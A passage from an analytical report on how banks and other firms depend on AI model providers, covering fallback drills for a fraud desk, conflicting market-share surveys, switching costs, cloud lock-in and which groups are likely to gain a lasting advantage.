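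The right fallback varies between organisations. A hospital that uses a model to draft clinic notes can ask doctors to type the notes themselves for a day, but a second model would need its own safety assessment. A utility has to plan for losing its model and its network together, because a storm that brings down power lines may also cut the connection to the data centre. So its control room needs a fallback that works during a power cut.

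### Where the open weights come from

The June suspension made open models more attractive. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Axios that customers have "no idea" whether the US government will cut off future models, including those from OpenAI and Google (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*).

The best open-weight models are Chinese. A bank that runs one on its own machines sends no data to China, but it can't easily find out whether the developer trained hidden behaviour into the model. American regulators have reportedly been asking banks whether they use Chinese technology. A bank should discuss using a Chinese model as a fallback with its supervisor before paying for the servers. It should also check which models other open models were built from, since a company elsewhere may have further trained a Chinese one.

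Supply from China may also become less certain. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

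Under these rules, a bank should therefore be able to keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded. The model's successor might arrive late, or not at all. The bank should store the weights with the software needed to run them, and treat the model as a temporary replacement that can be used for months.

The fraud desk can avoid these problems by accepting a weaker open model from another country, since it only needs a model that passes its acceptance test. Companies outside the United States and China also sell models. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, quotes Michael Pelosi of the Canadian company Cohere, who argues that a customer should control its own "off switch". Cohere competes with Anthropic and benefits when customers worry about losing access, but the June suspension supports his argument.

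### Can firms really switch?

A firm that uses several models may still be unable to replace one with another. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that 81% of enterprises run three or more model families, up from 68%. Messer co-founded Collective[i], an AI company, and encourages businesses to combine 30 or 50 specialised models, so a high figure helps Messer's argument. The figure is also weak evidence that firms have backups, because a bank might use Claude for programming, GPT for marketing and Gemini for fraud without having a tested replacement for any of them.

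Experience with actual moves is less encouraging. In the survey that Marshall reported, only 13% found replacing a live model almost effortless. The difficulty is in adapting the software and instructions that organisations have built around the model. Contracts are rarely the obstacle, since Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice.

*When the model goes dark*, by the cloud consultancy Cloudar, describes how software can fail when an organisation switches models. An application built for one model family depends on that family's way of requesting a tool, its field names and its method of counting tokens. If an organisation points the application at another family, the request arrives but the application can't interpret the reply. Cloudar notes that Amazon offers a common format for different models, which removes some of the work of switching for customers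 who use it from the start.

Instructions need adapting too when the model changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving an application called Tursio to newer models. This took significant work even with a prepared set of test cases, and the instructions grew from a few lines to a page. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* warns against judging a new model with instructions that don't suit it. If the fraud desk tests a backup with instructions written for Claude, it may reject a good model or choose one only because it resembles Claude, so it should adapt the instructions before running the acceptance test.

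### An exit drill

Ticong suggests testing a backup by removing the main model from a process for a while and seeing whether staff can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding instructions or waiting for engineers. The fraud desk could start with copies of old payments. Once that works, it could block its main model for two hours on an ordinary afternoon, with senior staff ready to stop the drill.

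| What the bank checks | What counts as passing | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Alerts reach the backup within ten minutes, without an engineer | The switch exists only on paper |
| Capacity | The backup handles 286 alerts an hour, the normal rate | The supplier's usage limit is too low |
| Accuracy | It misses at most four scams in 1,000 saved test cases and stays within the limit for wrongly held payments | The instructions or the model don't suit the task |
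| Payments | Each payment gets exactly one decision | Alerts get lost or duplicated during the switch |
| Records | The log names the model that answered each alert | Nobody could investigate a mistake afterwards |
| Return | The main model resumes without losing any alerts | The bank planned only half of the move |

The bank measures accuracy on saved cases because it already knows which of them were scams. If the backup fails any check, the bank shouldn't count it as a fallback until it has fixed the problem and repeated the drill. It should also repeat the drill whenever either model changes.

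Once a year, the desk should run on the backup for at least a week, because a two-hour drill is too short to test whether the bank could keep working if the provider withdrew the main model. A week is long enough to reach weekly usage limits and to find out how much the extra checking adds to the analysts' workload. In another drill, the bank should block everything that runs in one cloud, including its own systems there. This is the best way to find out whether the main model and the backup share a login service.

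Finally, the analysts should work for a day without any model. The estimate of 25 minutes per case may have been right when the bank introduced the assistant, but analysts hired since then may never have read a case without a draft. If a case now takes 32 minutes, the desk can clear only about 787 payments a day instead of 1,008. The bank would have to train its analysts, hire more or allow the desk to depend less on the model.

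## Who is likely to gain a lasting advantage?

A lasting advantage is one that survives the arrival of an equally good rival model. Suppose a new developer offers a model that screens payments as well as Claude Fable 5.2, at a slightly lower price. If banks soon move their fraud desks to it, Anthropic's advantage came from its model and is gone. If they stay because moving is too expensive, someone has a lasting advantage, though that may be the cloud company or the software vendor rather than Anthropic.

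### Market shares, and who counts them

Most published market shares come from companies with an interest in the result. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025. Its report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what enterprises spent on models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. Two months later Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, published a survey of executives at 100 very large companies. Its report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%.

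In each investor's survey, the company it had invested in came first. Both investors disclose their investments, and their samples differ enough to explain much of the gap between the results. Menlo's estimate includes start-ups that build programming tools and spend heavily on Claude, while the other survey leaves them out.

Ramp, which sells company cards and software for controlling spending, counts how many of its American business customers pay each provider. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that, by this count, Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time in April 2026. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives Ramp's figures for October.

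| Source | Its interest | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Another provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, late 2025 | Invests in Anthropic | Share of US enterprise spending through programming interfaces | 40% | 27% | Google 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Invests in OpenAI | Large companies using the provider's models in live work | 44% | 78% | |
| Ramp, April 2026 | Sells spending controls | US businesses paying the provider | 34.4% | 32.3% | Google 4.5% |
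| Kharazian, October 2026 | Sells spending controls | US businesses paying the provider | 44.8% | 40.6% | SpaceXAI 6.3% |

The April and October figures are probably not comparable. The July figures in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* imply that both providers gained at least seven points between April and June, although Ramp described OpenAI's growth as weak. A change of method may explain most of that jump. Ramp also undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini bundled with their office software.

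Ramp's October figures show that many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, but the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI.

### How long does a lead in models last?

OpenAI's early lead in enterprise spending did not give it a lasting advantage. On Menlo's figures, its share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The next change in share may depend more on price, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable.

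The market leader changed between 2023 and 2025, but customers still chose from a very small group. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The three companies alone contribute 50² + 12² + 7² = 2,693 for 2023 and 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 for 2025. A company seems more likely to keep its place in that group than to keep first place, because few companies can afford the computing needed to train a frontier model. SpaceXAI, a newcomer, increased its share of Ramp's businesses from 4.1% to 6.3% in a single month, but it already had enormous data centres.

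There is also a limit to what businesses will pay for the best model. In July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there, so each token cost about twice as much, on average, as one from Anthropic's other models. OpenAI's cheaper flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. A provider that spends heavily to stay slightly ahead may therefore find that most customers choose a cheaper model that is slightly worse.

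Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, and Kharazian reports a further fall of 21% over the month before the November update. Fortune (2026) concluded that tokens were starting to be priced "more like a commodity". The average fell partly because many customers chose cheaper models, so a bank that stays with one expensive model will see a smaller drop. Frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

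The providers depend on a few very large customers, who can bargain hard. About 1% of businesses generate 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* adds that two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, account for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX and GitHub Copilot to Microsoft, and both companies develop their own models.

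### Cloud companies and office software

Microsoft would lose little if a better model appeared, because it could sell that model too, as it already does with Anthropic's models. A bank that uses Microsoft 365 already has its documents, logins, contract and security approvals in place, so it can adopt a new model through Microsoft by changing a setting. A new supplier has to go through the bank's whole approval process first.

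Okta (2026), which sells login services, analysed access data from more than 20,000 organisations. In June 2026, Anthropic had more business accounts than any other company founded on AI, but fewer than half as many as Microsoft 365 and under a tenth as many monthly users. Many Microsoft 365 users may only open Word, so the comparison measures Microsoft's reach rather than its success in AI. Wang and colleagues' survey for Andreessen Horowitz asked about AI more directly. It found that 65% of large companies preferred an existing supplier's AI product when one was available, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot led in workplace chat. This finding goes against Andreessen Horowitz's interest, because the firm makes its money by backing start-ups.

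Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined lock-in among cloud companies and concluded in July 2025 that competition in the market was not working well, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It blamed charges for moving data out, technical differences between clouds and Microsoft's licence terms.

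The remedies have been slow. In October 2026, more than fourteen months later, the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft had cut their switching fees but should do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). Barriers also remain for customers who want to use several clouds at once, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). On the same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) covers Microsoft's business software, not its cloud. The CMA cited barriers to switching and was looking into bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals, according to Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026).

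The cloud decision is a poor guide to lock-in for simple uses of a model. A bank with ten years of records in one cloud has to move them all when it leaves, whereas the fraud desk has almost nothing to retrieve from its model's provider. It is a better guide for an agent that works inside Microsoft 365, because the bank's documents, permissions and approvals that the agent uses are also kept there.

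Direct sales could weaken the cloud companies. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable getting models without going through a cloud company, up from about 40% in March 2024. Stronger remedies from the CMA would also help weaken the cloud companies, particularly if those remedies made it easier to use another company's assistant with Microsoft's documents.

### The same assurance programme at two banks

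Large user organisations may gain because they can spread the fixed costs of assurance over more use. In an invented example, two banks adopt the same fraud assistant and run the same tests, logs, supplier checks and fallback drills. Each draft the assistant produces saves £7 of analysts' time after deducting the model's fee.

| | Small bank | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 100 | 2,000 |
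| Alerts a year | 36,500 | 730,000 |
| Analysts' time saved in a year | £255,500 | £5,110,000 |
| Cost of the assurance programme | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Assurance cost per alert | £10.96 | £0.55 |
| Result | Loses £144,500 | Gains £4,710,000 |

The small bank would lose money if it used the model with adequate checks, because it would need about 157 alerts a day to break even. It would do better not to use the model, or to use it without adequate checks and accept the risk. Part of the cost of checking is fixed, because either bank needs about 3,800 cases per version to tell a 3% error rate from a 2% one. The large bank gets that many alerts in two days, while the small bank takes 38.

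In practice the small bank could probably spend less than £400,000, since financial rules usually allow a firm to do less where the risk is smaller. But a complete log and a tested fallback would still cost it more than a twentieth of what they cost a bank with twenty times as many alerts.

The large bank would keep its advantage even if a rival provider released a better model, since both banks would have to test that model too. But small banks could remove the advantage by sharing the work. If 20 small banks with similar customers shared three-quarters of the programme, each would pay £15,000 for the common part and £100,000 for its own tests. The small bank's loss of £144,500 would then become a gain of £140,500.

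The Bank of England's survey is consistent with this explanation. A few firms had a large share of all reported AI systems, and Wraight adds that almost half of respondents had ten or fewer. But large firms have more work to automate, so the survey can't show that assurance is what holds small firms back. techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reports that smaller firms and new entrants can find regulatory pathways difficult to navigate.

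Compliance costs can also favour large suppliers, as happened after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as showing advertisements or counting visitors. Soon after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration, measured by squared shares as above, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

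A bank that has to justify every supplier might likewise drop a small fraud-software company and keep Microsoft. But the bank would have to replace the fraud software, whereas a website can delete an advertising tracker in minutes. The overall effect also faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study measured concentration among suppliers, not whether large websites gained on small ones.

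FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services, shows how a shared standard can help suppliers but also exclude some of them. Once one agency has approved a service, others can reuse the evidence, so the supplier doesn't have to start again with each customer. But the first approval is expensive. In *Cloud Security* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office reported that estimates of the cost to agencies and suppliers ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. A company that expects $50 million a year from government work can justify a $2 million approval much more easily than one that expects $500,000.

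The scheme also created business for companies that already had approval. Palantir, a software company, sells other companies access to its approved environment, and Anthropic joined that programme in 2025. FedRAMP differs from bank assurance because it controls access to one very large customer, the US federal government, whereas a new supplier to banks needs no central approval and can start with a single willing bank. FedRAMP also assesses the security of a service, but doesn't measure how often a model gives wrong answers.

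### What does it cost to leave?

Moving the fraud desk to another supplier might cost £150,000 in rewriting, testing and new approvals. If the bank looks three years ahead, its present supplier can charge up to £50,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the bank would save money by leaving. On a bill of £73,000, that is a premium of about two-thirds. If the bank has already tested a backup and could leave for £30,000, the supplier can charge only £10,000 a year more.

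Leaving a supplier becomes harder as a bank builds more around it. The fraud assistant needs instructions and an acceptance test. A payment agent also needs permissions, spending limits, approval screens and a log that investigators can follow, and staff get used to how it works. Messer compares this with Oracle's databases. Oracle's customers could write instructions in SQL, a public standard that works with any database, or in Oracle's own language, PL/SQL, which was faster and did more. Many chose PL/SQL and could later leave Oracle only by rewriting decades of code.

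The comparison is useful but may exaggerate the danger. A bank writes most of its instructions to a model in ordinary English, which any rival model can read, though the instructions may need adapting. AI is also good at rewriting software, so leaving a provider may be cheaper than it was for Oracle's customers. The closest equivalent to PL/SQL is the agent software that providers now sell with their models, which includes memory, tool connections and approval settings that may not work elsewhere.

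The figures on switching conflict. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports Menlo's mid-2025 finding that only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. Wang and colleagues found that some large companies kept OpenAI's older models because they still worked well enough, and concluded that switching costs were rising.

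Ramp found the opposite. In its May 2026 report, 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) calls the cost of moving from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's Codex "minimal". That is plausible for programming, since a programmer can tell within hours whether a new assistant's code works. A bank needs months to judge a fraud assistant because it has to wait for victims to complain.

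Growth can also change market shares without anyone switching. Menlo's figures show spending through programming interfaces rising from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, while Anthropic's share rose from 24% to 32%. These figures imply that Anthropic's revenue grew from $0.84 billion to about $2.69 billion. It could have achieved this by winning 38% of the new spending, even if every existing customer had kept spending as before. Frequent changes of market leader are therefore weaker evidence of easy switching than they seem.

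The company that the bank can't easily replace can charge a premium. If the bank's workflow runs on a vendor's software, and that software can use several models, the vendor can charge the bank more and make the model providers compete for its business. Vendors appear to have a large market. Menlo reports that enterprises bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, and that $19 billion of the $37 billion they spent on generative AI went to applications.

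Vendors' positions are not secure, however. According to Menlo, start-ups took 63% of application revenue in 2025, up from 36% in 2024, so established companies lost their lead within a year. Menlo backs some of these start-ups, and its total probably understates the established companies' share because it excludes AI features inside existing products such as accounting software. A provider can also enter a vendor's market with its own application, as Anthropic did in programming with Claude Code.

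### What has early access been worth?

Early access to a model ends when the model goes on general sale, so it can produce a lasting advantage only if a firm uses the head start to win something it can keep. A bank that repairs its own software eight weeks early is safer for eight weeks, and then its competitors catch up. A security company has more to gain. If it builds a scanning product before its competitors have the model and signs customers to three-year contracts, it will still have most of those customers when the model is available to everyone.

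There is almost no evidence that firms have gained in this way. The flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found are good evidence that the model works, but not that the partners gained on their competitors. No published study appears to compare the breaches, costs or sales of admitted firms with those of similar firms left out. A fair comparison would be hard because Anthropic admitted companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which were already ahead of most competitors. The demand for trusted partner status that The Information reported may mostly reflect a fear of being left out.

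The slow uptake of Fable 5 is another reason for doubt. In July any business could buy it, and Ramp considered it the best model on the market, but most businesses in Ramp's sample mainly used cheaper models. A few weeks of exclusive access to a stronger model are probably not worth much for ordinary work, but they may be worth far more in security, where attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws.

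### Auditors, open-weight developers and governments

Auditors' business doesn't depend on which model leads, since each new one gives them more to examine. Their advantage would come from experience, access to providers and a reputation that supervisors recognise. A bank's board that may have to defend its choice of auditor will prefer a familiar name. Four firms audit nearly all of Britain's hundred largest listed companies, which is a discouraging precedent, but the market for auditing frontier developers is too young to show whether it will go the same way. Governments could keep it open by accrediting many firms. Consultancies that help customers through confusing rules would lose work if the rules became simpler.

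Open-weight developers are the least likely to gain a lasting advantage, because anyone can host a copy of their models. A developer that raises its hosting price loses customers to other hosts. According to Fortune (2026), companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and easier to control. Use is still low. Menlo found that open models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% to 11% in a year. As a rough measure of open-model use, Ramp tracks the share of AI-spending businesses that pay platforms hosting many models. That share rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.4% in August, but these platforms also sell closed models, so the true share using open models is lower.

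Open models can still affect prices more than this suggests. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the use of open models is concentrated among the firms that rely most heavily on AI. Such firms provide most of the closed providers' revenue, and a firm that could run an adequate open model can resist a price rise without switching.

The US government gains power rather than profit, and the June suspension of Fable 5 showed the extent of that power. A good open model or a non-US supplier would reduce it, but an equally good model from OpenAI or Google would not have, because American export law also covers those companies. Each suspension gives foreign customers another reason to look for an open or non-US alternative. Other governments have influence mainly as customers and as regulators of their own firms.

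### The case for supplier choice

techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (November 2026) argues that British finance can manage this dependence through competition. It calls digital sovereignty a defining issue for firms that rely on other companies' technology, but does not conclude that they should build their own. Wraight quotes techUK's view that these firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", because capability, control and choice are what matter.

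Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes the main recommendations, which are that financial firms should buy and assess AI more consistently, have contracts that cover the withdrawal of a model, and duplicate fewer supplier assessments. Reducing duplication would help small suppliers most, because the same assessment takes up a much larger share of their staff time than of a large supplier's. If 50 banks each send a small company an 80-hour questionnaire, answering them takes 4,000 hours, or more than a year's work for two employees.

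techUK's members sell technology to banks, so they benefit if banks keep buying instead of building. The argument is still mostly right. Hardly any bank could train a frontier model, and owning one would not help if it soon fell behind. Shared assurance would lower the costs that exclude small suppliers and small banks, although FedRAMP is a warning that the first approval can remain expensive.

Falling prices, changes in which developer leads, usable open models and customers who pay two providers are good evidence of competition between model developers. They are much weaker evidence about whether cloud companies, office software makers and large users will gain a lasting advantage, because none of these depends on one developer staying ahead. Cheaper models may even help Microsoft, which can offer them to its existing customers.

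### A ranking by strength of evidence

The table ranks each group by how strong the evidence is that it has an advantage it would keep even if others had an equally good model, not by how much it stands to gain.

| Rank | Group | Finding so far | What would erode the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud and office-software companies | Very little switching between clouds, and large companies prefer existing suppliers | Stronger CMA remedies, direct sales by providers |
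| 2 | US government | It has already cut off customers worldwide | Good open or foreign models, limits set by courts or Congress |
| 3 | Large user organisations | They run far more AI systems, though the reason is uncertain | Shared testing, simpler rules for small firms |
| 4 | Frontier providers | Three companies dominate, but first place has changed hands | Cheaper training, new entrants, good open models |
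| 5 | Makers of software between model and user | Large revenue, but leadership changed within a year | Providers' own applications, workflows that customers can move |
| 6 | Auditors and consultancies | Demand is growing, with little evidence of who profits | Open accreditation, simpler standards |
| 7 | Firms given early access | Useful security work, but no measured commercial gain | General release of the model |
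| 8 | Open-weight developers | Low use, and anyone can host their models | Already weak, because others can copy the product |

The forecasts are less certain than the findings. Cloud and office-software companies will probably keep their advantage for several years, because regulators have moved slowly and customers have little reason to move their documents when a new model comes out. Large banks will probably extend their lead over small ones until someone organises shared testing on a useful scale. Software vendors may move up the ranking if AI agents take over more work, since a bank can replace a model more easily than the permissions and approvals built around it.

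The providers' position should become clearer in 2027. Kharazian reports that businesses' spending on tokens grew by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. If growth stays that slow, a provider will have to take business from its competitors to gain much share, and the figures will show how hard it is for customers to leave.
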